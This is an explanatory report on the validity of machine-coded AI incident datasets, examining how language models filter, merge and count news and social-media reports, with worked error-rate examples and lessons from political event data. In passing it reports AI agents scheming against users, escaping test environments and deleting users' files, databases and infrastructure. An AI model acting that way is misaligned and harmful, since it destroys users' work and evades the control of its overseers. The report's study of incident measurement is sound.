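# Validity problems in machine-coded datasets of AI failures

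## How language models turn reports into counts of AI incidents

AI incident datasets are public records of cases where an AI system caused harm, nearly caused harm, or misbehaved in some defined way. Most are compiled from news stories, and at least one from social media posts. Editors used to do most of the work by hand, deciding which texts described an incident, which described the same incident, and what kind of incident it was. Since late 2024, language models, the type of AI system behind chatbots, have taken over much of this work. Governments, journalists and researchers now cite the resulting counts as evidence of how often AI fails.

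Social scientists call this work coding. The coder, who may be a person or a language model, applies a codebook of written definitions and rules. For a language model, the codebook is in its prompt. A report is one text about a failure, while an incident is the occurrence itself, which many reports may describe.

### One accident, seventeen reports

On December 5, 2018, a can of bear repellent burst in an Amazon warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey, and the fumes made workers ill. The accident is Incident 2 in the AI Incident Database, which holds 17 reports on it. The reports give different numbers of people hurt. The most common figure is 24 workers hospitalized, but one account gives "at least 17", and another gives one worker in critical condition and 54 others needing treatment. *OSHA investigates Amazon warehouse bear spray accident that left worker critical* (2018), a local news story,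 gives one worker in critical condition and "another 24", for a total of 25. Christian's *An Amazon Warehouse Robot Sprayed 24 Workers With Bear Repellent* quotes a union president who spoke of "80 plus workers".

Youn (2018), in *24 Amazon workers sent to hospital after robot accidentally unleashes bear spray*, reported that 24 workers went to five local hospitals and that 30 more received treatment at the scene. This explains most of the disagreement. Both 24 and 54 are right, because the first figure includes only the workers who went to hospital and the second also includes those treated at the scene.

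The accounts also differ on the cause, which matters more. In most of them, a robot or an "automated machine" punctured the can. In two of the 17, which open with the same words and look like copies of one newspaper story, the can fell off a shelf. If it fell, the incident may not have involved AI, in which case it does not belong in the database. Even if a machine punctured the can, nobody seems to have established how autonomous the machine was, and the database codes its level of autonomy as "unclear/unknown".

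*Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) reproduces, as a worked example, the title and description that the editors settled on for one incident. The title is about a warehouse robot that ruptured a can, and the one-sentence description mentions 24 workers in hospital. This entry adds one to a count of incidents and 24 to a total of injuries taken from the descriptions. The other 30 people and the shelf appear only in the reports.

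### Four datasets

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is the only one of the four main datasets in which people still select and merge the reports. It opened in 2020, is maintained by a coalition of academic, industrial and non-profit bodies, and covers alleged harms and near-harms involving an AI system. Members of the public submit reports, and editors decide whether to accept each one and which incident it belongs to. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) put the latest incident number at 1618 by the end of July 2026, with 148 incidents added since the start of May. Atherton, an AIID editor, warns against reading clusters in those entries as frequencies. For example, they include a run of cases from Kosovo partly because Atherton worked backwards through the local press there. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, nonetheless uses the AIID for its yearly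 total, which was 362 incidents for 2025.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label every incident in the AIID by type of risk, cause, risk level under the European Union's AI Act, and severity of harm. It adds no incidents of its own. The researcher Simon Mylius created the first version and presented it as a proof of concept in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025). Arcola AI now runs the pipeline, according to MIT, and the severity scale has grown from 10 categories of harm to 13. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) argues for using a model because human review becomes impractical as reports multiply. It lists the Red Cross movement's *World Disasters Report 2026* and Time magazine among the places where the tracker's output has appeared. The Time article, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), used the labels to report which kinds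 of incident were rising and which were falling, and mentioned that the method still lacked full validation.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, produces the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) by coding news automatically. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes no step at which a person reviews an entry. AIM defines an "incident" as an event in which an AI system led, directly or indirectly, to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A "hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The hazard category is very wide. On a single day in November 2026, it included Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese optical components and a German official's forecast that AI would cost 800,000 jobs over 15 years. In the middle of that month,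 AIM listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, more than eleven times the AIID's highest incident number. The OECD bases its own policy analysis on these data, as in *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), and Stanford HAI charts them beside the AIID's.

The Loss of Control Observatory is a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. It looks for cases of "scheming", which *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for lesser behaviour that may lead to it, such as an AI agent acting against its user's intentions. The paper reports 698 incidents between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026, all found on X, where users post screenshots of their exchanges with AI systems. Eastern Eye reported that the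 Observatory recorded more than 300 in July 2026 alone.

The Royal Australian Air Force repeats that July figure on a reading page for its personnel. The figure also appears in AIM. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an AIM entry, treats a news story about the Observatory's monthly total of over 300 incidents as a single AI incident.

The four datasets are not fully independent. The tracker inherits every decision the AIID's editors make about what to include, Mylius worked on both the tracker and the Observatory, and AIM and the AIID draw on largely the same press coverage. A trend that appears in two of them is therefore less well confirmed than one that appears in two independent datasets.

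### From text to number

Each dataset turns texts into totals in five steps: collecting, filtering, merging, classifying and counting. The middle three steps vary in their order and in who or what carries them out.

| Step | AIID and MIT tracker | AIM | Loss of Control Observatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | Public submissions and editors' own searches | News tagged with AI concepts | Posts on X that match keywords and carry an image or a chat link |
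| Filter | Editors | Two language models in turn | Two language models in turn |
| Merge | Editors | Clustering software, then a language model | Clustering software, then a hand check of 14 viral cases |
| Classify | A language model | A language model | A language model |
| Count | Incidents | Incidents and hazards | Incidents that score at least 5 out of 9 |

If the warehouse accident happened today, Event Registry, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day, would group the stories about it into one "event". It would pass the event on to the next stage of AIM only if the event was tagged with an AI concept such as machine learning or facial recognition. A story about a robot and a can of bear spray might well lack such a tag, and the accident would then be excluded before any language model processed it.

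If it got through, it would join about 1,000 other AI-related events that day. A small model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then go through the individual articles in the same way, and if the labels differ, the event takes the most common one. With 17 articles, the two about the shelf would be outvoted, but many cases have only three articles, and one more careless story could then change the label.

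Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, next writes the title and summary and fills in fields such as harm type, severity and country. It uses three articles from different outlets, chosen by the outlets' ranking in their own countries. The number of people recorded as hurt, 24 or 54, would depend on which three articles were chosen.

The next step is to merge reports of the same event. Software finds the ten summaries in AIM that are closest to the new one, and o3-mini is used to check whether the new event belongs with any of them. AIM keeps adding articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". A story published two weeks later about the workplace safety investigation could therefore be recorded as a second bear-spray incident.

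The OECD's methodology page puts the final count at around 10 incidents or hazards a day in one place and 30 in another. Stanford HAI found a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026, or about 14 a day. That is closer to the lower figure, but the Stanford HAI series may exclude hazards.

The Observatory's pipeline has the same parts but discards a much larger share of its input. Shaffer Shane and colleagues began with 3,391,950 posts. They instructed a cheap model to keep anything borderline, and it kept 183,420. They then instructed a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to choose the lower score when in doubt, and 895 posts reached the pass mark of 5 out of 9. Merging these posts left 698 incidents. Of these, 516 had scored exactly 5, so a pass mark of 6 would have left 182.

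In the MIT tracker, the editors finish filtering and merging reports before the model starts. Mylius's original version called the model twice for each incident. The first call summarised the reports, listed the harms and assigned the risk categories. The second rated severity from the list of harms alone, because Mylius had found that commentary in the original reports misled the model. This precaution is sensible, but it means that if the first call lists only 24 of 54 injured people, the second rates severity without the other 30.

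### The precedent in political science

Political scientists have been turning news into counts for much longer. Their records, called event data, list who did what to whom, when and where. For example, a coder would break the invented headline "Police arrest protesters in Lagos" into an actor (police), an action (arrest) and a target (protesters), then add the date and place. With decades of newspapers coded this way, a researcher can plot the number of arrests per month or use it to forecast unrest.

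*Socio-political Events of Conflict and Unrest* (Olsen, Simon and colleagues, 2024) surveys the main projects. The first widely used ones, the World Events Interaction Survey and the Conflict and Peace Data Bank, relied on people to read the news and code it by hand. Hand coding is still used where accuracy matters most. Regional experts at the Uppsala Conflict Data Program read articles every month to record deaths in organised violence, and the ACLED project does similar work on a wider range of events, including protests.

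Automated event coding began in the late 1980s with the Kansas Event Data System, which matched words in the first sentence of each Reuters story against lists of actors and verbs. Its successors include ICEWS and GDELT, the two best-known machine-coded datasets. ICEWS began as an initiative of DARPA, the US military's research agency, to forecast conflicts. GDELT, an academic project, is about ten times larger and has looser criteria for including events. Both classify events with CAMEO, a scheme with more than 20 event types and over 200 subtypes. Olsen and colleagues describe a trade-off between quantity and quality, in which researchers use hand-coded data where it covers their question and machine-coded data otherwise.

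Political event data are the closest precedent for AI incident data, closer than the aviation safety databases that people in the field often cite. Aviation databases rest largely on reports from crews, airlines and investigators, whereas event data are based on journalism, as AIM is entirely and the AIID is mostly. Olsen and colleagues write that, for political scientists, a news article is "but a clue to what happened". AI incident data are produced through the same steps as event data, and with both it is tempting to treat a count of stories as a count of things that happened.

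One large difference is that the older systems matched text against dictionaries, while language models read whole texts. A system that stops after the first sentence of a bear-spray story will count the 24 people in hospital but miss the 30 treated on site, whereas a language model can read on and add them up. But when a dictionary system made a mistake, its builders could find the entry responsible, correct it and run everything again. A language model provides at best a written justification, which is also model output. The MIT tracker stores one for each decision. Event datasets are also moving away from dictionaries. POLECAT, the intended replacement for ICEWS, uses trained neural networks instead.

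### How to tell whether a coder is any good

Coding is reliable if repeating it, or having different coders do it, gives the same labels. If two editors read the warehouse reports separately and both write down 24, their counts are reliable. Coding is valid if the labels and counts match what the dataset is meant to measure. The figure of 24 is a valid count of people who went to hospital, but not of people who needed treatment. Checking validity usually requires a gold standard, meaning labels made by human experts that testers treat as correct, such as two specialists' agreed scores for 50 posts.

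The other terms describe yes-or-no decisions, and a made-up day of news can illustrate them all. Suppose 1,000 events come in and 10 are real AI incidents. The base rate, the share of all events that are real incidents, is 1%. A model flags 20 events, 8 of which are real incidents. Its precision, the share of flagged events that are real incidents, is 8 out of 20, or 40%. Its recall, the share of real incidents that it flags, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of non-incidents that it flags, is 12 out of 990, or about 1.2%.

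The model has doubled the day's count, even though that last number sounds excellent, because non-incidents are so numerous that a tiny error rate among them produces more false alarms than there are real incidents. The two incidents the model missed aren't apparent from the published total because the false alarms more than offset them. Missed cases are a known problem with automation in event data. Olsen and colleagues cite a filter for a database of protests in autocracies that halved the human coders' workload but discarded 10% of the relevant articles, a recall of 90%.

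Reliability is the easiest of these qualities to demonstrate for a language model, by running it again, and it is easy to mistake for accuracy. If the codebook asks how many people needed treatment, a model that copies the figure 24 from the AIID's description on every run will be perfectly reliable, but its answer will be wrong.

A language model can score posts consistently and still often disagree with experts. When Shaffer Shane and colleagues were choosing a model for the Observatory, they ran nine models three times each over 52 posts and measured agreement on a scale, corrected for chance, on which 1 is perfect. Each model's three runs agreed with one another at 0.81 or better. Against the consensus of two human experts, however, one model scored between 0.21 and 0.40, and four more scored between 0.41 and 0.60. The experts may have been wrong on some posts, and their own agreement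 with each other was 0.70. But disagreement between two people is at least a sign that a post is hard to judge, and that sign is missing when a model repeats the same score.

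## Deciding whether a report describes an incident

Most of the text a dataset collects does not describe an incident, so a relevance filter has to separate the few reports that do from product news, opinion columns, forecasts and jokes. The filter can let in false positives and miss real incidents.

A stricter filter lets in fewer false positives but usually discards more real incidents. False positives are much easier to find, because anyone browsing a public dataset can notice one and complain, whereas finding a missed incident means going back through the discarded material.

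The AI Incident Database asks people to submit cases they are unsure about, because its editors hope to develop shared criteria by examining the submissions. An automated filter applies criteria that someone has already written into a prompt, and it labels doubtful cases just as it labels clear ones.

### AIM's filter

AIM filters each event twice, first by its summary and then by its articles, and the event takes the most common label among the articles. In the OECD's example, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are labelled hazards. If no article is labelled an incident or a hazard, AIM labels the event "unrelated" and removes it.

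Screening summaries before articles protects AIM better against false positives than against misses. A product announcement that passes the summary stage can still be rejected at the article stage. But a real incident rejected because of a vague summary appears not to be reconsidered, since the article stage confirms the labels of events that passed the first. If each stage kept 95% of real incidents and their errors were unrelated, about 90% would pass both.

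The vote among articles is sensible, but its value depends on how independent the articles are. If a model labels each article correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, a vote among three articles would be right about 97% of the time. In practice, outlets copy agency stories and each other, and the same models label every version with the same instructions, so a phrase that causes an error in one article may well cause the same error in others.

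Articles about the same story can also get different labels. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a laboratory study of scheming. AIM grouped the coverage under the OECD entry *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* and labelled it a hazard, which seems right for behaviour that had so far harmed nobody. Three of the articles have the same TechCrunch headline and presumably the same text, yet the model labelled TechCrunch's own version a hazard and the copies on Yahoo! Finance and RocketNews "complementary information", a label for background and updates. It labelled a MediaNama article an incident. It labelled a ZDNet article complementary information, even though its explanation mentions "plausible future harm", which is the OECD's test for a hazard.

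These errors didn't change the result of the vote because most of the other articles were classified as hazards. If the three TechCrunch copies had been the only coverage, the event might have been left out of the dataset altogether.

The OECD's description of its method lists three labels (incident, hazard and unrelated). The description published in September 2025 was unchanged in December 2026, including the models it names. Yet the explanations in recent entries refer to two more labels, "complementary information" and "beneficial use". The models must therefore be using a codebook that differs from the published one, and an outsider can't tell how the extra labels affect the vote.

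AIM's running total gives a better estimate of how many events the filter accepts. It rose from about 18,935 in mid-November 2026 to the OECD's figure of about 19,660 in early December, or roughly 30 entries a day. This matches the higher of the two daily figures on the methodology page, although the OECD may also have been adding older events. AIM processes about 1,000 events a day, so it keeps around 3% of them. If the filter wrongly accepted 1% of the irrelevant events, about 10 of the 30 daily entries would be irrelevant.

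### Twenty entries from one page

Of the 20 newest entries in early December 2026, eight were classed as incidents and 12 as hazards. On a strict reading of the OECD definition, which requires actual harm, only two of the eight describe a single event that qualifies. In one, a Vietnamese fabric seller used ChatGPT to copy a designer's work. In the other, a South Korean pupil used a hidden camera and AI to cheat in exams, but this qualifies only if "harm to communities" is interpreted generously.

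The other six fail in different ways. In one, a scammer in Taiwan used AI-generated photos to ask an 81-year-old man for money, but bank staff and the police stepped in and the man lost nothing. The model classified the case as an incident, even though its own explanation says "the harm was narrowly averted". The case would belong in the AIID, which covers near-harms, but under the OECD definition it looks like a hazard.

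Another entry concerns allegations, which the officials deny, that members of the US government obstructed investigations into the smuggling of Nvidia chips. The entry's explanation treats the chips as AI systems. The OECD defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions, which a chip being smuggled does not do. Two more entries summarize crime over a year or a season, one covering AI-enabled fraud in Brazil and the other phishing in Hungary. The last two report official action: new Chinese rules on insider trading, and plans by the European Commission to investigate earlier cases in which AI agents escaped their test environments.

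Twenty entries from two days are far too few to estimate AIM's precision, and a more lenient reader would accept several of the six. But the entries do give some idea of what the false positives look like. None is absurd, because each involves both AI and harm, and the mistake is about how the two are connected.

False positives among the hazards are harder to define. The 12 hazards include warnings from the head of MI6, Bill Gates and the investor Jaan Tallinn, as well as Elon Musk's plans for self-driving Teslas. One entry combines a Samsung robot due for launch in 2027, Chinese proposals on emotional attachment to robots, and a Chinese arms maker's military robots. The OECD's definition of a hazard is broad, but it requires the development, use or malfunction of an AI system, and a warning is none of these. If every warning counts as a hazard, the hazard count will track how often prominent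 people voice worries about AI in public.

### Protests that GDELT counted and nobody held

Political scientists have measured errors of this kind in data on protests. *Growing pains for global monitoring of societal events* (Wang, Kennedy and colleagues, *Science*, 2016) reports two sets of tests on GDELT and ICEWS.

Wang and colleagues first tested reliability by comparing the two automated datasets with two others that also record protests. MITRE, a US non-profit, had coded the Gold Standard Report by hand from local and international newswires in Latin America. SPEED, from the University of Illinois, combined human and automated coding. The researchers expected the four datasets' counts to rise and fall together but not to match, because the datasets had different sources and purposes.

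| Datasets compared | Agreement on protests |
|---|---|
| GDELT and ICEWS | Average correlation of 0.317 across Latin America |
| GDELT and the hand-coded set | Average correlation of 0.222 |
| ICEWS and the hand-coded set | Average correlation of 0.229 |
| SPEED and GDELT | 17.2% of records match on the day |
| SPEED and ICEWS | 10.3% of records match on the day |

A correlation of 0 means two series have no linear relationship, and a correlation of 1 means they rise and fall in exact proportion. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in one series that the other accounts for. That share is about 10% for GDELT and ICEWS, and about 5% for either of them and the hand-coded set.

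Agreement was better in some conditions. Both automated datasets captured the surge of protests in Venezuela in early 2014. Correlations were also higher when Wang and colleagues counted by week or month instead of by day, and for countries that the Western press covers often, such as Brazil. If the same is true of AI incident data, a large change in a monthly total is more reliable than a daily spike, and counts for the United States are more reliable than counts for countries that English-language outlets rarely cover.

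The second set of tests checked validity, using the web links that GDELT had begun to publish for most of its records. Wang and colleagues found working links for 344,481 of the 431,549 protest records up to July 2, 2014. They removed duplicates and stories that lacked protest keywords or concerned another time, which left 113,932 records that were very likely to be about a current protest. A machine-learning classifier classified only 49.5% of these as describing an actual protest, and a hand-coded sample of 1,000 records gave roughly the same result.

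Wang and colleagues also report that, after all the cleaning, 21% of GDELT's valid links pointed to a true protest. The published counts give 16% (roughly half of 113,932, or about 56,400, out of 344,481), so the 21% presumably has a different denominator. On either figure, at least three-quarters of the linked records were not distinct, real protests.

ICEWS did much better. About 80% of its keyword-filtered events were protests, and fewer than 20% of its records were duplicates. The researchers found similar problems in both datasets for the other 19 types of event.

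ICEWS was therefore far more precise than GDELT, yet its correlation with the hand-coded set was almost identical, at 0.229 against 0.222. Removing false positives evidently isn't enough to make a dataset's counts track real events. Missed events probably explain some of the mismatch, since a dataset that records only a small and shifting share of real protests will also diverge from the true count. The datasets also had different purposes. The designers of ICEWS were interested in strategic dealings between states, while the hand-coded set concentrated on local matters. Reporting only precision for an AI incident dataset would not reveal this problem.

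Hoffmann, Santos and colleagues, in *Lifting the Veil on the Use of Big Data News Repositories*, later examined GDELT's protest data for six European countries over seven years. They argue that such data are as much the result of many barely visible tasks as the starting point for research. For example, a researcher could count 344,481, 113,932 or about 56,000 protests in the same 344,481 links, depending on which cleaning steps they apply.

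### Which of these errors a language model avoids

Wang and colleagues trace some of the errors to coding one sentence at a time, without its context. This works well enough for a plain statement that police arrested protesters, but it can turn "Thousands marched here 20 years ago" into a protest dated today, or "Unions will march on Friday" into a protest that may never happen. Dictionary matching adds errors when a word has several meanings, such as "rally" in a report on share prices.

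A language model that reads the whole article should avoid almost all errors of the last kind, and it can usually distinguish planned events from past ones. But AIM keeps events identified as future ones in its data, classifying them as hazards instead of incidents, and its headline total includes both.

Old events that return to the news are a harder problem. A model can work out from an article that the harm happened long ago, but it will exclude the story only if the codebook has a rule about dates, and the OECD's definitions have none. In November 2026, the OECD listed an incident about pupils in South Korea who cheated with smart glasses, although the entry's own summary dates the cases to 2023. Another November entry is about Australia's decision to create an AI regulator. AIM labelled it an incident because the decision was prompted by an OpenAI agent's breach of a government website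 in June. The model's explanation correctly describes the regulatory plans as a response to an earlier event, but adds that they "do not override the incident classification", and the breach went into the data with a November date.

Whether such an entry inflates the total depends on duplicate merging, that is, on whether AIM already holds the original event and can match the entry to it. Accepting the entry as relevant repeats the old failure of GDELT and ICEWS in a different way.

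Language models can add context that a report doesn't contain, whereas older software went wrong by using too little context. According to the explanation for another November entry, about a Bulgarian proposal to flag disability decisions for review, AI involvement "can be reasonably inferred" from the description of automated software. Labeling the chips as AI systems and the failed scam as a harm were errors of the same type. A reader who checks the explanation will find a fluent argument for the wrong label, which is more persuasive than a bad dictionary match and takes longer to reject.

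A filter that uses only an article's text cannot correct the article's errors. If every account of the New Jersey warehouse accident had blamed a robot, a perfect reader would have accepted it as an AI incident even if the can had simply fallen off a shelf.

### When a study of 698 incidents becomes one incident

On March 27, 2026, news outlets began reporting on Shaffer Shane and colleagues' study, which counted 698 scheming-related incidents. AIM collected 15 articles about the study under the OECD entry *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm*. It classified 14 of the articles as incidents and one as a hazard, and recorded the study as a single AI incident.

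The vote of 14 to 1 is less decisive than it looks because all 15 articles go back to one study. Seven have Greek headlines, two of which are identical. The other outlets include the discussion forum Democratic Underground and a site called End Time Headlines, although the OECD describes AIM's sources as "reputable international news outlets".

The exception was an article on the website The Cool Down. The model's explanation was that no direct harm had been reported. The study does report direct harm. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe a coding agent that deleted a service's entire live infrastructure, including two and a half years of student submissions, and another that wiped a user's drive, including years of photographs. But the filter can only label the article's text, so its explanation may be a fair reading if the writer concentrated on the warnings and left those cases out.

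AIM's entry of August 29 likewise counts more than 300 cases as one incident. It covers the Observatory's July figures, which were almost double June's. Stories on those figures included The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). The model's explanation, as published by the OECD, refers to "multiple realized harms" and gives the scale of the incidents as a reason for the label. So the model detected many incidents, but the published method has no rule for that case.

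One can reasonably argue that neither entry is an error. The OECD defines an incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events" that leads to harm. Hundreds of cases in which AI agents disobeyed their users can count as a series of events, and some of them did cause harm. AIM also calls itself a "media discourse monitor", and one entry per story makes sense in a record of what the media discuss. Its labels also follow the OECD's distinction between hazards and incidents, since it labelled the September 2025 laboratory study of scheming a hazard and the study of scheming in real use an incident.

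The argument against treating the report as one incident is stronger for counting. The 698 cases involved different products, users and months, and have little in common beyond appearing in the same paper. Counting them as one incident is like counting a year's car crashes as one crash. The date is also wrong, because the cases happened between October 2025 and March 2026, and March 27 is the date of the press coverage. Any case that made the news separately could also be in AIM twice.

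In one of the November entries, Anthropic's Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes during a routine editing task, and the professor later recovered them. The OECD's AIM counts this as one incident. It also counts the 2026 study as one incident, although the study covers 698 cases, most of them similar to this one.

So the label is defensible, but the entry doesn't belong in a count of incidents. The codebook is more at fault than the model. A codebook could exclude statistics and studies, or put them in a separate category. AIM has no such rule, so it also lists a survey as one incident. In that survey, 19.1% of US workers replaced by AI said their employers had later asked them back.

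A few such entries make little difference to a total of nearly 20,000, but their number may grow because counts of AI failures now make the news. Each monthly release from the Observatory can add one incident to AIM, regardless of how many cases the Observatory found that month.

### Small error rates among millions of posts

AIM keeps about 3 in 100 events, and the Loss of Control Observatory keeps fewer than 3 in 10,000 posts. When real cases are that rare, a false-positive rate too small to notice in a test can still account for much of the final count.

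Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched for expressions of shock or fear as well as terms related to scheming, so they expected many irrelevant posts. The first model rated each post's signal of scheming as none, low, medium or high, and 183,420 of the 3,391,950 posts remained after this screening.

Early versions of the second model's prompt produced inflated scores, so Shaffer Shane and colleagues told the model to score conservatively and to "default to mundane error" when it was unsure whether a behaviour was scheming or an ordinary fault. They also told it to exclude or heavily penalise the kinds of post that had often caused false positives in testing. It was to give low scores to promotional content, scams, memes and jokes because these were more likely to contain faked screenshots. For any score of 7 or more out of 9, it had to consider whether a sceptical AI safety researcher would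 find the incident genuine and noteworthy. The model gave 895 posts a score of at least 5.

These are good safeguards, but they are instructions, and having them doesn't show how much they reduced the error rate. The table below uses made-up false positive rates for the second model to show why the error rate matters.

| Assumed false positive rate | False positives among the 183,420 screened posts | Share of the 895 |
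|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | About 92 | 10% |
| 0.1% | About 183 | 20% |
| 0.2% | About 370 | 41% |
| 0.4% | About 730 | 82% |

At a rate of 0.1%, a fifth of the 895 would be wrong. At 0.4%, only about 165 would be real.

The false positive rate can't be much higher than that, since 895 false positives would make it only 0.49%. A developer could therefore truthfully advertise that the model rejects 99.5% of irrelevant posts even if all 895 were mistakes.

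The monthly figures narrow the range further. In the first month, only about 0.2% of the screened posts scored 5 or more, so the false positive rate then can't have been much above 0.2%. It could have averaged 0.4% over the whole period only if it rose later. A constant rate also couldn't explain why the share of posts scoring 5 or more tripled to about 0.6% by the last month. Either real cases became more common among the screened posts, or the model made more mistakes, perhaps because users were posting more hard-to-judge screenshots.

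The Observatory's test on 52 posts is much too small to settle the matter. Even if all 52 had been irrelevant and the model had rejected every one, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 6%, more than ten times the highest rate in the table.

Faked or misleading posts also cause false positives, and even a better reader might miss them. A link to a chat is hard to forge, but anyone can edit a screenshot, and a model can judge only whether it looks plausible. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that some inauthentic posts may remain and that their method for excluding experiments is imperfect. They compare their data to the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients report their own reactions to medicines. The comparison is fair for an early-warning system, where a few false reports do little damage because somebody investigates before acting, but it is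 less reassuring for a published total, which every false report inflates.

Misses could be just as numerous. The first model rejected about 3.2 million posts. If one in ten thousand described a real incident, which is again only an illustrative rate, the filter lost about 320. The first model's recall would then be at most 74%, even if all 895 of the posts that it passed on and that later scored 5 or more were real. Some losses at this stage are likely, although the model was instructed to aim for high recall. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe the surviving posts using the definition of a "high" signal, so posts rated "medium" apparently dropped out. The "medium" rating covers specific and concerning behaviour with limited evidence or context, which might include a real incident that a user reported with a single cropped screenshot.

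The conservative scoring will have caused more misses at the second stage. About 182,500 of the screened posts scored below 5. If one in a thousand of those described a real incident but got a 4 because the model gave the lower score, as instructed, the Observatory missed roughly another 180.

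## Merging reports of the same incident

A single failure often leads to many posts. Of the 895 posts that passed the Observatory's filter, 112 were about one case, in which the AI agent OpenClaw deleted a user's emails. Newspapers also repeat each other, as with the 17 reports on the bear spray. Before counting incidents, a dataset's makers have to define what one incident is so that they can decide which reports belong together.

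### Six deletions by the same product

Between December 2025 and March 2026, six posts on X described Anthropic's Claude deleting data. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list the losses: a mobile app's folder, a database, about ten times as many bookmarks as the user had wanted to remove, user accounts, call records, and a Downloads folder. The posts concerned different users, and the first and last were 67 days apart.

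Six similar deletions of data can be counted as one incident or six, depending on the purpose of the count. To measure how often people lose data, researchers should count all six. For a catalogue of things that can go wrong with AI, one entry might be enough, because developers would learn little from a seventh deletion.

The AIID's editors faced this problem early. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) discusses a facial recognition system at Israeli checkpoints and asks whether every misidentification of a Palestinian should be a separate incident. Editors index each incident by hand, so they would soon run out of time if it were. The paper proposes grouping such cases as "variants", which are incidents with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as a known one. Editors collect variants under the first incident and number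 them after a dot, so the third variant of incident 2, a bear-spray accident, would be AIID:2.3. A count of incident numbers therefore excludes variants.

The six deletions only partly fit this definition, because they share a product and a type of harm but have different causes. For example, one deletion came from unchecked links between folders and another from a script that removed too much. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) advises editors to mark incidents as merely "related" if the mechanism differs substantially. It also allows a separate incident where grouping would hide distinct actors or places. One careful editor could therefore record the deletions as one incident with five variants, while another could record six incidents.

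Some incidents in the AIID overlap by design. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes Russian disinformation campaigns as long-running problems that contain many separate harms. A deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, has its own incident number, and so do some of the wider campaigns. The editors' guide permits both kinds of record if each is useful. This helps people who search the database, but anyone who adds up the incidents may count the same harm twice. The paper also mentions the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud. Editors could record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family accused.

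The Observatory has no variants and counts each occurrence, so the six deletions count as six. That suits its purpose of tracking how often such behaviour happens, but its total and the AIID's are therefore in different units.

### Two errors and one threshold

Software can still group reports wrongly after a dataset's makers have decided what counts as one incident. The two possible errors are recording one incident as several (a false split), which raises the count, and recording several incidents as one (a false merge), which lowers it.

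Most merging software gives each pair of texts a similarity score and joins the pairs that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false merges but increases false splits. Often no threshold avoids both errors, because two reports of the same incident can have less in common than reports of two different incidents.

A made-up set of six reports shows the problem. A and B are first-day stories about a warehouse accident, and C, published weeks later, is about the safety investigation into it. D and E describe how a coding agent deleted one user's files, and F describes how the same agent deleted another user's. There are three incidents: ABC, DE and F. Suppose A and B have a similarity score of 0.8, as do D and E. F scores 0.6 with both D and E, while C scores only 0.4 with A and B. All other pairs score close to 0.

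| Threshold | Groups | Incidents | Pairwise precision | Pairwise recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | AB, C, DE, F | 4 | 100% (2 of 2) | 50% (2 of 4) |
| 0.5 | AB, C, DEF | 3 | 50% (2 of 4) | 50% (2 of 4) |
| 0.3 | ABC, DEF | 2 | 67% (4 of 6) | 100% (4 of 4) |

The last two columns show how to score merging. Six reports make 15 pairs, of which four belong together: A–B, A–C, B–C and D–E. Pairwise precision is the share of pairs joined by the software that belong together. Pairwise recall is the share of pairs belonging together that the software joined.

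The software merges the investigation story with the other two only when the threshold is below 0.4, and at that level it also wrongly merges F with D and E. The only threshold in the table that gives the right total is 0.5, where the software leaves the investigation story separate but still merges F with D and E. The first error adds an incident to the count and the second removes one, so a correct total is poor evidence that the software merged the right reports.

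Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) built *RiskNet*, a dataset of AI risk incidents drawn mainly from English and Chinese news. They trained a classifier to judge whether two reports describe the same incident, using examples from two public collections of AI incidents, the AIID and AIAAIC. The classifier was right on 96.3% of 244,489 test pairs.

The classifier's precision is more informative than its high accuracy. Precision was 50.6%, meaning that about half of the pairs it joined were wrong, and recall was 82.2%. Together with the accuracy, these figures imply that only about 3.8% of the test pairs belonged together, so a program that never joined any reports would have been right 96.2% of the time. The test was hard, however, because the non-matching pairs came from reports that looked alike.

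### How political scientists removed duplicates

Political scientists have long had the same problem, and GDELT's protest records were full of duplicates. One of the simplest remedies is the one-a-day filter, which keeps one record for each combination of actor, target, type of action and day. Lowe, who wrote a version for the statistics language R, says the filter rests on the assumption that matching records "are in fact the same event reported twice". Lowe includes an example dataset cleaned this way, supplied by the makers of the Kansas Event Data System.

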